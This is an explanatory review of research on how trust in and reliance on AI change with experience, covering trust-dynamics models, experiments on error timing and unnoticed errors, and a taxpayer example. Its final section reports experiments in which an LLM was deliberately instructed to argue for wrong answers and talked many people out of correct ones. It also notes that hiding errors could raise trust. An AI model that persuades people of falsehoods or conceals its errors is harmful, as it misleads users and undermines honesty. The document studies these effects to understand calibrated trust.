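# How human trust in and dependence on AI change with experience, and why the changes are hard to measure

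## Trust, reliance and dependence, and what it means for them to change nonlinearly

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in automation examine when people hand work to machines and whether they are right to do so. The field developed around autopilots, ships and factory controls, and it now covers large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of its vocabulary comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that opens with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

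Lee and See concluded that trust changes nonlinearly as people use a system. If the change were linear, every success would add a little trust and every failure would take the same amount away. To describe how trust departs from this pattern, we first have to distinguish trust, reliance and dependence, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech.

### What the terms mean

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This is close to Lee and See's definition, which they reached after comparing many others. The most widely used of those defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, and some writers defined it as the act of putting oneself at risk. Usage still differs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim,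 Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a state of willingness to be vulnerable.

Lee and See preferred to define trust as an attitude because behaviour also depends on other things. In their account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. The later steps are also affected by factors such as workload, lack of time and self-confidence, which is a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the AI. Anyone who defines trust as behaviour will mistake the effects of a heavy workload for a change in trust.

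Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an AI's answer or handing it a task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case. They add that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

Overreliance is relying on an AI where its performance does not warrant it. Underreliance is turning down good help. Accepting wrong advice is not quite the same as overreliance, although Raees and Papangelis, like many researchers, count it that way. Biswas (2026) gives a numerical example in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, and the user's best available policy is to accept its answers unchecked. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, the expected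 error is 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15 per task. A user who follows this policy accepts some wrong answers without relying on the AI more than its performance warrants.

A person is dependent on an AI when they find it hard to do without it, because of lost skill, habit or emotional attachment. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, say dependence begins when people need an LLM for tasks they could once do alone. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 chatbot users in the United States, aged 18 to 25, how they understood dependence. Respondents described it as constant use, delegated decisions and fading abilities. One programmer had noticed their coding skills weaken as they wrote less code and reviewed more of it. Another respondent felt they needed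 to talk to a chatbot before making a decision.

Emotional dependence is the part of dependence that consists of feeling a need for the AI and distress at being separated from it. For example, in one item of the questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), respondents rate whether fear of losing their emotional connection with the AI would make them sad and anxious.

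### A chatbot and a tax return

A person's reliance on AI can increase while their trust in it stays the same. A hypothetical taxpayer, Ruth, asks a chatbot about her tax return each spring. One year her finances get complicated, the deadline is close and an accountant costs too much, so she asks more questions and copies more of the answers onto the form, though she trusts the chatbot no more than before.

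Something similar may be happening in the United States. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* (2026) cites Adobe polling in which about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier. Julie Siegel, a former Treasury official, told CBS that people were turning to LLMs because the government had withdrawn its free filing tool. Trust seems to have slipped over the same period. The Journal of Accountancy's *AI loses ground to pros as taxpayers rethink who should do their taxes* (2026) reports a survey in which 37% of respondents would consider trusting AI over hiring a professional, a smaller share than in 2025. But the two polls had different questions and respondents, so they cannot show that any one person came to use AI more and trust it less. According to OpenAI figures reported by GovTech (2026), there were about four times as many tax-related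 searches on ChatGPT in early 2026 as a year before. Those figures don't show whether individuals changed either, because growth in the number of users would also raise the total.

Ruth's trust can rise without changing what she does. A friend shows her the chatbot's clear and correct explanation of the deduction for tips, and she comes to think well of it, but her accountant already handles her return.

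Overreliance can grow even if Ruth doesn't change. If Congress rewrites the rules on deductions and the chatbot keeps describing the old ones, more of the answers she accepts will be wrong, even though she trusts the chatbot as much as before and accepts the same kinds of answers as often. Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, similarly warned CBS that a general question about deductions may bring back a summary of ones that no longer apply.

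Dependence can build up even when the chatbot is right every time and Ruth is right to use it. After five years of good answers, she has forgotten how to work through the form, and an outage in April would leave her stuck. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and overdependence as a pattern of substituting the AI for one's own judgement and learning. They say the two can reinforce each other, but each can also arise alone. Ruth may still feel no attachment to the chatbot. She would be emotionally dependent if she felt she needed its company and became upset when she could not have it.

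### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A system's reliability, r, is the share of cases in which it is right. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and r. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead people to misuse the system, and below it is distrust, which may lead them to neglect it. We can represent Ruth's trust as t, the share of answers she expects to be right, so her trust is well calibrated when t = r. This simplifies a little, because t is a belief, and Lee and See treat trust as an attitude based on beliefs.

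Ruth could be well calibrated on average and still trust the wrong answers if her trust has poor resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in reliability. Suppose the chatbot is right on 95% of questions about tax concepts and 60% of questions about current deductions, while Ruth expects 80% and 75%. If she asks equally many of each, her average expectation equals the average reliability, 77.5%. But she expects a gap of only 5 points between the two topics, when the real gap is 35. She will probably check answers about concepts more than she needs to and answers about deductions less than she should.

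Specificity concerns what a person's trust applies to. With high functional specificity, Ruth has one opinion of the chatbot as an explainer and another of it as a source of current law. With low functional specificity, she has a single opinion of the whole product. The difference matters for taxes. Bruckner told CBS that AI can be great at explaining a complicated tax concept in plain English, but Siegel pointed out that an IRS form headlined "No tax on overtime" might lead an LLM to conclude, wrongly, that nobody owes tax on any overtime pay. Functional specificity does not guarantee resolution, since Ruth might hold separate opinions of the two functions that hardly differ.

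Trust also varies in temporal specificity, which is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do and low when it follows only long-term changes. If a new tax law lowers r in January and Ruth's trust doesn't fall to match until June, she trusts the system as much during the filing season as she did last year. Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay and expect it to make reliance unstable.

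### How use feeds back into trust

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. Trust combines with self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of using the system to form an intention to rely on it. Circumstances such as time pressure then determine whether the person acts on that intention. When people use the system, they see how it performs, and this changes their trust and so their next decision about relying on it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies the same idea to chatbots that make things up, treating trust as a recursive process in which past interactions shape later judgements.

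The loop can keep trust low or raise it. People who distrust a system seldom use it, so they learn little about what it can do and have little reason to trust it more. People who trust it highly may watch it less closely, and their trust can keep growing even if it sometimes fails. A small initial difference in trust between two users may therefore grow into a large one. In Lee and See's illustration, one operator tries the automation and comes to trust it much more, while another, only slightly warier, works by hand and trusts it less over time.

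How much people learn about an AI by using it depends on what they get to see. A chatbot's answer doesn't show whether it is right. To find out, Ruth needs either verification, which means checking the output independently before using it, or ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer after she has decided. With taxes, that feedback may arrive a year later in a letter from the tax authority, or never. Biswas builds this difficulty into a simulation whose users can work alone, accept an answer unchecked or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism. This is a plausible assumption of the model, not a finding about people.

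*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that the loop can also break at several places. After receiving feedback, a user may report the same belief as before, change the belief in the right direction but by too little, or change it and still rely on the AI exactly as before. A researcher who records only the user's final decisions cannot tell which of these has happened.

### Five shapes of nonlinear change

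Trust changes nonlinearly when equal changes in experience produce unequal changes in trust. In the linear case, ΔT = k · Δx, where Δx is a change in experience, such as in the share of right answers, ΔT is the resulting change in trust, and k is a constant. T can also stand for reliance or dependence. Each shape in the table departs from this linear relationship in a different way, and the examples are invented.

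| Shape | How it departs from the linear rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal response to good and bad events | k has one value for successes and another for failures | One wrong answer costs the chatbot more of Ruth's trust than one right answer had earned. |
| Levelling off | k shrinks as experience builds up | Ruth's tenth good tax season adds much less to her trust than her second did. |
| Threshold | k is near zero until x passes some value, where T jumps | Ruth shrugs off two mistakes in a year, but at the third her trust collapses. |
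| Hysteresis | T depends on the path by which x reached its present value | The chatbot now serves Ruth and her brother equally well, but she knew it when it was worse and still trusts it less. |
| Rise and then fall | k changes sign | A little help improves Ruth's own grasp of tax, and a great deal of help erodes it. |

Each shape needs different evidence, and a curved line on a graph of trust over time does not establish any of them. Lee and See describe the change in trust after a fault with a first-order differential equation, in its simplest form dT/dt = (T\* − T)/τ. Trust moves towards the level T\*, and the time constant τ sets how slowly it gets there. The curve is steep at first and then flattens. The equation is still linear, so a fault that lowers T\* twice as far also lowers trust twice as far at every later moment.

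To show that trust responds unequally to successes and failures, a researcher has to compare a success and a failure of the same size, starting from the same level of trust. Someone who already rates their trust at 9 out of 10 has much more room to fall than to rise, so the scale alone can make failures appear to matter more. When failures really do change trust more than successes, psychologists call this negativity bias. Modellers can reproduce the pattern by combining linear relationships. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes switching between linear equations, while the Beta model gives successes and failures separate weights.

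Showing that a change has levelled off requires many measurements of the same people and a way to rule out more mundane explanations. *The Belief Update Gate* lists several reasons why a person's reports might stop changing: their expectations may have settled, new evidence may no longer be strong enough to change what they report, or they may be tired of the question.

Researchers can detect a threshold only if they vary reliability in small steps around the suspected point and look at each person separately. If everyone has a threshold but in a different place, the average across people is a smooth slope. For some people, a single mistake may be enough to cross the threshold. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes "all-or-none thinking", the belief that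 one should abandon a machine if it makes an error.

To test for hysteresis, a researcher needs one group whose system improves to a given reliability and another whose system declines to it. Lee and See use the term for a delayed response that depends on the direction of the change, but a delay is temporary, so the researcher has to wait to see whether the two groups' trust converges. If it does, trust was only slow to adjust. If the groups still differ under the same conditions, the direction of the change had a lasting effect, which in mathematical models happens only in particular cases.

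To show that an outcome rises and then falls as exposure increases, researchers need a dose-response curve, which plots the outcome against the amount or intensity of exposure. The curve must cover at least three levels of exposure, because a straight line fits any two points. Heavy users differ from light users in many ways besides how much they use AI, so the curve is better evidence of cause and effect if researchers assign the amounts at random.

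## How successes and failures change trust

Early studies of trust in automation mostly collected one rating at the end of an experiment, so they couldn't show how trust changed along the way. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992), participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. They ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice, with two pumps and a heater that they could leave on automatic or control by hand. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped a long way after each fault, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021).

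Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it out in full. With n for the number of the trial, it is

T(n) = φ₁T(n−1) + A₁[P(n) + φ₂P(n−1)] + A₂[F(n) + φ₃F(n−1)] + noise.

P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F marks a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and φ₁ is the proportion of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If φ₁ is 0.8 and φ₃ is zero, a fault that lowers trust by 3 points on one trial leaves it 2.4 points lower on the next and 1.9 points lower on the one after. Lee (1992) reported this kind of lag in the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, where the effects of faults spread over several trials.

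Present trust therefore depends on earlier trust, but the equation is still linear, so it predicts that a fault lowers an operator's trust as much after ten years with the plant as on the second day. It can give trust values below 1 or above 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that the equation doesn't explain why these influences should add up, and that it needs measures of performance and faults that may not exist outside this experiment.

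### A model that keeps a tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model in which trust becomes harder to move as experience accumulates. They represent trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Here a is a running total of the evidence in the machine's favour, and b is the total against it. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

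t = a / (a + b).

A success adds w_s to a only, and a failure adds w_f to b only. Each person has their own weights w_s and w_f and their own starting values of a and b.

A person who starts with a = b = 50 has trust t = 0.5. With the weights Guo and Yang use to draw one of their figures, w_s = 20 and w_f = 50, a success on the first task raises this person's trust to 70/120, or 0.58, and a failure lowers it to 50/150, or 0.33. After 100 tasks, 90 of them successes, a is 1,850, b is 550 and trust is 0.77. One more success then raises trust by only 0.002, and one more failure lowers it by 0.016, about a tenth of the drop from a failure on the first task.

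Some algebra shows what sets the size of these steps. A success raises t by

(1 − t) · w_s / (a + b + w_s),

and a failure lowers it by

t · w_f / (a + b + w_f).

If t is what the person expected, a success exceeds the expectation by 1 − t and a failure falls short of it by t. The fraction that follows these terms in the formulas is a learning rate, and it shrinks as a + b grows, which is why trust levels off. Even when the two weights are equal, a failure can lower trust more than a success raises it. At t = 0.9, for example, a failure moves trust nine times as far as a success does, so a large drop may only mean that the person trusted the machine a great deal beforehand.

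Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detection was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Each person did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang used data from the other 38 people to estimate which weights were likely, then fitted the model to the person's first ten ratings and updated it with every tenth rating after that. The average error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and Yang also adapted Lee and Moray's time-series model and a third model, OPTIMo, to use only the machine's record of successes and failures. Their errors were 0.101 and 0.139, respectively.

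They suggest that their model did better partly because it captures the levelling off. Its accuracy also depends on the person giving ratings fairly often, and the error grew to 0.085 with a rating only every 25 trials. For most people, the fitted weight for failures (w_f) was larger than the weight for successes (w_s).

Some participants did not behave at all as the model predicted. Guo and Yang sorted people into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust follows the machine's record and then settles; "oscillators", whose trust swings widely; and "disbelievers", whose trust stays low whatever the machine does. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout. One of the two sorting criteria was the size of the model's error, so an oscillator is partly just someone the model fits badly.

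The types seem to recur. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three among 130 people using threat detectors that were 62 to 70% reliable. Disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect little of the technology beforehand, and they were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Oscillators tended to be more extraverted and to report more positive moods. A decision tree using seven such traits classified 70% of people correctly.

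### Why predicted trust ends up below reliability

The model also gives the level at which trust settles. After n tasks with a machine of reliability r, about rn tasks have succeeded and (1 − r)n have failed. So a has grown by rn · w_s and b by (1 − r)n · w_f. When n is large, the starting values hardly matter and n cancels out, leaving

t\* = r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f).

If successes and failures have equal weight, t\* = r and trust is perfectly calibrated. If failures weigh more, t\* is below r at every reliability except 0 and 1. For example, with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, each failure counts as much as two and a half successes. If a machine is right seven times in ten, its successes then have a total weight of 140 and its failures 150, so trust settles at 140/290, just under one half.

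| Reliability | Average weight of successes per task | Average weight of failures per task | Long-run trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

Raising reliability from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 0.13 to long-run trust, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.17. The second gain is larger because failures carry more weight than successes. As successes replace failures, the total weight per task falls from 29 at a reliability of 0.70 to 23 at 0.90, so each further replacement changes a larger share of the total. The slope of the curve is w_s·w_f / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)², which is about 1.2 at a reliability of 0.70 and 2.4 at 0.99. If this is right, people will react more strongly to a small change in a very reliable system than to the same change in a mediocre one.

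These numbers only illustrate the formula, since Guo and Yang did not estimate 20 and 50 from data. A trust of 0.48 is a point on a line from no trust to complete trust. It does not mean that a person expects 48% of answers to be right, because people may not use the line as a percentage scale.

An older experiment allows a rough check of the curve. In *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory with the help of a warning light. They completed 30 trials with each of four versions of the light, which were right 100, 90, 80 and 70% of the time, and learned after every decision whether the glass was faulty. Their average trust over the last five trials with each version rose almost linearly with the light's accuracy (correlation 0.9996).

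That seems to count against a curve that steepens, but such a curve can also produce a high correlation across only four points. The model's predictions for those four reliabilities, with weights of 20 and 50, have a correlation of 0.994 with reliability. Also, every participant used the perfect light first, and Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to run from that person's lowest to their highest. A proper test would need more levels of reliability, especially above 90%, where the predicted curve is steepest.

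### Do failures count for more than successes?

Most experiments with simple automation find a negativity bias, meaning that failures change trust more than successes do. Yang and colleagues found this bias in a study of 75 people, who looked at a series of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose, saw an algorithm's suggestion, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the algorithm.

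However, the same success or failure did not always change trust by the same amount. A wrong suggestion lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and a correct suggestion raised trust more when the person's first choice had been wrong. A single pair of weights cannot reproduce this, because the algorithm performed identically in the cases that people judged differently. Ruth, the taxpayer from the previous section, might lose more trust over a mistaken deduction that led to a penalty than over one that her accountant caught.

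Yu and colleagues measured how consecutive failures and successes changed trust on a scale from 0 to 1. One failure lowered trust by 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three by 0.58. The gains from consecutive successes levelled off, with four in a row raising trust by 0.203 and five by 0.205. They left out repeated ratings at the very top or bottom of the scale, which reduces the distortion from the scale's limits.

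Guo and Yang's model fits the successes but not the failures. In the model, each further failure in a run lowers trust by less than the one before, because less trust remains and it rests on more experience. Among Yu and colleagues' participants, the third failure lowered trust by 0.26 and the first by only 0.17. People may take three errors in a row as a sign that the machine has broken, rather than that it is a little less reliable than they thought. But even the least accurate light would have produced fewer than one run of three failures per person on average, so the figure of 0.58 comes from few events.

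A more recent experiment found that the bias can reverse. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a cloud of coloured dots, along with an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. People judged whether the AI was right and learned the correct answer each time. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its stated confidence was too high in one condition and too low in another.

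Li and Steyvers then fitted a learning rule in which a person's baseline trust changes by the prediction error (the difference between what happened and what the person expected) multiplied by a learning rate. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.46 after the AI's errors and 0.29 after its successes. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes. People learned most from the outcomes that showed what was wrong with the confidence scores. This suggests that negativity bias may depend on what someone has to learn about a system as well as on a general tendency to dwell on failures. However, participants did not rate their trust. Li and Steyvers inferred it from participants' judgements of whether the AI was right or wrong, and their model matched 75% of those judgements.

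In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) also inferred trust from people's decisions. They had 245 online workers guess whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a machine-learning model that was right about 15 of the 20. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumed that each worker was in one of three unobservable states (low, medium or high trust) and moved between them with certain probabilities.

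Compared with wrong advice, correct advice made people less likely to move to a lower state. It made them slightly more likely to move to a higher state, but only if they had just rejected the AI's advice. For people already following the AI, correct advice seems to have preserved trust without increasing it. However, the three states come from decisions to accept or reject advice, so they are closer to a tendency to rely on the AI than to an attitude.

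### When the error comes and how bad it is

In Guo and Yang's model, the order of successes and failures does not affect final trust. An early failure lowers trust more at the time than a later one, but two people who start alike and see the same number of successes and failures end up with the same trust. Several experiments suggest that order does affect real people's trust, though their results differ on whether early or late errors reduce it more.

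In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to play either a military operator or a social media moderator and watch an AI classify 14 images. For most of them, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes. An earlier group of 117 people had judged which false alarms were severe.

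Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end. The average was 2.72 when a severe mistake came last and 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant said of the AI, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

When Freel and colleagues compared the conditions pair by pair, only those in the military setting differed significantly. The evidence that timing and severity interact was also weaker (p = 0.08) when they excluded people who had seen no mistakes. Because they asked about trust only once, straight after the last image, people who saw a late mistake had no chance to see the AI do well again. Their low ratings could reflect a temporary drop in trust that a few more correct answers would have reversed.

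In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tracked trust and reliance as 208 participants assessed 14 legal cases before and after seeing algorithmic advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Early errors therefore seemed to harm reliance more, whereas in Freel and colleagues' study, which used a single rating, late errors seemed to harm trust more.

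*When Algorithms Err* (2023) also found in two experiments that early errors do more damage, but the damage lasted longer than in Kahr and colleagues' study. An early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while a late one reduced it less and only temporarily. Timing no longer mattered significantly when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. Kahr and colleagues' participants gave their own assessment first and made the final decision, which may partly explain why their reliance recovered.

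Findings on how stakes affect trust are also mixed. Freel and colleagues found that people were more sensitive to a severe, late error in the military setting. Li and colleagues found that trust was steadier when more was at stake. Workers who lost 20 points for a wrong answer were a few percentage points more likely to stay in the same trust state than workers who lost 5. The two teams may have measured different things, because Li and colleagues changed the penalty for every wrong answer, while Freel and colleagues changed the task's scenario.

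### First impressions and late feedback

If people judge each outcome against what they expected, their initial expectations should affect their trust. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports an experiment on spotting deepfakes. Computational modelling linked people's willingness to agree with an AI to their changing trust in it, which depended on how capable they expected it to be.

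Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), covers longer periods. Besides the legal cases, it includes a delivery-planning task in four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr found that some first experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, as one would expect from Guo and Yang's shrinking learning rate, but Kahr warns that the recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. An experienced user may forgive an error that should have made them more cautious.

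In most of these experiments, people found out within seconds whether the machine had been right. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, delayed feedback by a day. In each of five sessions, with two days between sessions, 53 people used an AI's recommendations to decide whether soldiers were present in 30 images. The day after each session, everyone received a ranking of their score. One group also learned how many points they and the AI had each scored, and another saw six of the images again with the correct answer and the AI's explanation.

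Fer and colleagues trained several statistical models to predict people's trust ratings from the second session onwards. A version of their best model explained about 70% of the variation in those ratings. Removing each person's initial trust from the model lowered that figure to 52%. Removing any one of the variables describing the feedback's content changed the 70% figure by at most about two percentage points.

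The study had no comparison group with immediate feedback, so it does not establish that late feedback hardly affects trust. Initial trust may also predict later ratings simply because some people habitually choose high numbers and others low ones. Fer and colleagues left out the first session, when ratings varied most, and a rating can stay the same while the belief behind it changes. They do show that, once ratings have settled, differences between people are much larger than the differences this feedback made.

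### From warning lights to chatbots

The most mathematically precise models of trust are based on the simplest machines. Lee and Moray, Guo and Yang, and Yu and colleagues used data from pumps, drones and warning lights. The later experiments are described as being about AI, but Freel and colleagues simulated their image classifier, and Li, Lu and Yin used a conventional machine-learning model that advised people by giving one of two answers. None of these studies tested the long-run formula on people using an LLM.

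Guo and Yang list assumptions that limit their model, and several fit chatbots poorly. The model treats every outcome as a success or a failure, but a chatbot's answer can be partly right. It also requires the person to see the outcome immediately, and an unnoticed error may even count as a success. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examines the problem of unnoticed errors using LLM assistants that are right always, half the time or never.

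The model also assumes that reliability stays constant, but developers keep updating chatbots and the facts keep changing. Suppose Ruth's trust follows the model, with the weights and starting values used above, and her chatbot has answered 90 of her first 100 questions correctly. Then Congress changes the tax law, and the chatbot's reliability drops to 70%. Her trust is 0.77 at that point and should eventually fall to 0.48, but getting halfway there will take about 83 more questions, even if she learns the correct answer to every one. If she had asked 1,000 questions before the change, getting halfway would take about 800 more.

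## What happens when users do not notice errors

Ruth cannot lose trust in her chatbot over a mistake she never discovers. If it tells her about a deduction that no longer exists and the tax authority never writes to her, the answer looks as good to her as a correct one. Most experiments in the previous section avoided this problem by giving people immediate feedback.

### Adding unnoticed errors to the model

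Guo and Yang's model, with its weights w_s for successes and w_f for failures, needs only one more number to allow for errors that go unnoticed. Let m be the share of errors that a person notices, and suppose that every other error passes for a success. With a system of reliability r, the person then sees failures in a share (1 − r)m of all answers and takes the rest for successes. Trust settles at

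t\* = [1 − (1 − r)m]·w_s / ([1 − (1 − r)m]·w_s + (1 − r)m·w_f).

This extension is an illustration added here. Guo and Yang did not propose it, and the values of m below do not come from data.

Suppose Ruth's chatbot is right 90% of the time and the weights are again 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. If she notices one error in five, she sees a failure in only 2% of answers and counts the other 98% as successes. The average weight per answer is then 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 for successes and 0.02 × 50 = 1 for failures, so her trust settles at 19.6/20.6, or about 0.95.

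| Share of errors noticed (m) | Failures seen per 100 answers | Long-run trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Ruth's trust exceeds the chatbot's reliability once m falls below about 0.43. In general, this threshold is m = w_s / ((1 − r)·w_s + r·w_f). If successes and failures had equal weight, the threshold would be 1, and any missed error would push trust above reliability. With these weights, she can miss more than half of the errors before she trusts the chatbot too much, because negativity bias makes her overreact to the ones she sees.

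Trust in this model depends only on how many failures a person sees. If a system is right 97% of the time and users notice every error, they see three failures per 100 answers. They also see three if the system is right 70% of the time and they notice one error in ten. Both systems end up with a trust of 0.93, so a developer could raise trust just as well by making errors harder to notice as by reducing their number.

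The result is almost the same if missed errors leave trust unchanged instead of raising it. With m = 0.2, trust would then settle at 18/19, which still rounds to 0.95. Counting correct answers in full, even though nobody has checked them, has a much larger effect. If Ruth learned only from a random sample of answers that she verified, her trust would still settle at 0.78, but more slowly.

### Five conversations with an advisor

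*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments on how people respond to a chatbot that is consistently wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They got only about half right.

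They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In most conversations the advisor was an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer, and Jones and colleagues recorded how many people it persuaded.

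In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the advisor persuaded 95% of those it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time and 61% of those it had always misled. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the advisor persuaded students it had misled four times in a row about as often as those it had always advised correctly.

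The fifth question in these experiments was one the participant had felt unsure about, so the advisor did not need to be very convincing. The third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question that each person had been most confidently right about. The advisor now always argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, so everyone it persuaded made a mistake. Jones and colleagues also assigned people at random to receive feedback or not. Among those who had conversations with the LLM, it persuaded the following shares:

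| | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Feedback protected people from an advisor with a bad record. But when feedback confirmed a good record, two-thirds of people gave up a correct answer, even though participants had been 95% sure of their answers on average.

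Other students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. Hints persuaded 17% of people overall, while conversations persuaded 42%. When students received feedback, a good record made both hints and conversations more persuasive. So the students may have learned only that the advisor's answer was a good clue, without developing trust specific to a conversation partner.

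People without feedback did reject some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own and 48% of the false ones. Yet those who had faced only false claims were no more sceptical of the advisor by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If so, m should count only the errors that a person both notices and treats as evidence that the system is unreliable, which may be far fewer than the errors they reject.

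How well people resist false claims also depends on what they already believe. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that true claims were about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones when people were 50% confident in their original answer. At 90% confidence, the gap was 17 points. People probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of, where their existing beliefs protect them least. Confidence was also a poor guide to the truth, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

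### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found little sign of the common pattern in which people begin cautiously and grow more trusting as a system proves itself. In their fourth experiment, which they ran online with feedback, an LLM persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. In the first experiment, the always-wrong advisor's success rate at persuading people fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations as participants received feedback.

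This is evidence against a slow build-up of trust, but it is not decisive. The first conversations in the fourth experiment contained more true claims than the last ones. In a fairer comparison, which Jones and colleagues had not planned in advance, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. There was little room for a larger rise, and participants may have built up their trust in chatbots long before the study.

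The second experiment is also relevant to the extended Beta model, in which trust rises because users count unnoticed errors as successes. Without feedback, persuasion did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. Over the five conversations, people may therefore have kept their initial level of trust rather than trusting the advisor more for answers they could not check.

In the fourth experiment, some participants played the advisor themselves. They won people over in 65% of all conversations, compared with 83% for the LLM. A good record also helped them less. In the fifth conversation, people sided with an always-right LLM 90% of the time and a half-right one 55% of the time, but for human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%. The human advisors often lacked the knowledge to explain a correct answer well, which may have cancelled out the benefit of having been right.

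The study's design makes it unclear how far these results apply to ordinary use. The LLM misled people on purpose, and unintentional errors may be easier or harder to catch. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. Feedback was either immediate and authoritative or absent, while real feedback is often late and ambiguous. The comparison between having feedback and having none also included only students at one American university.

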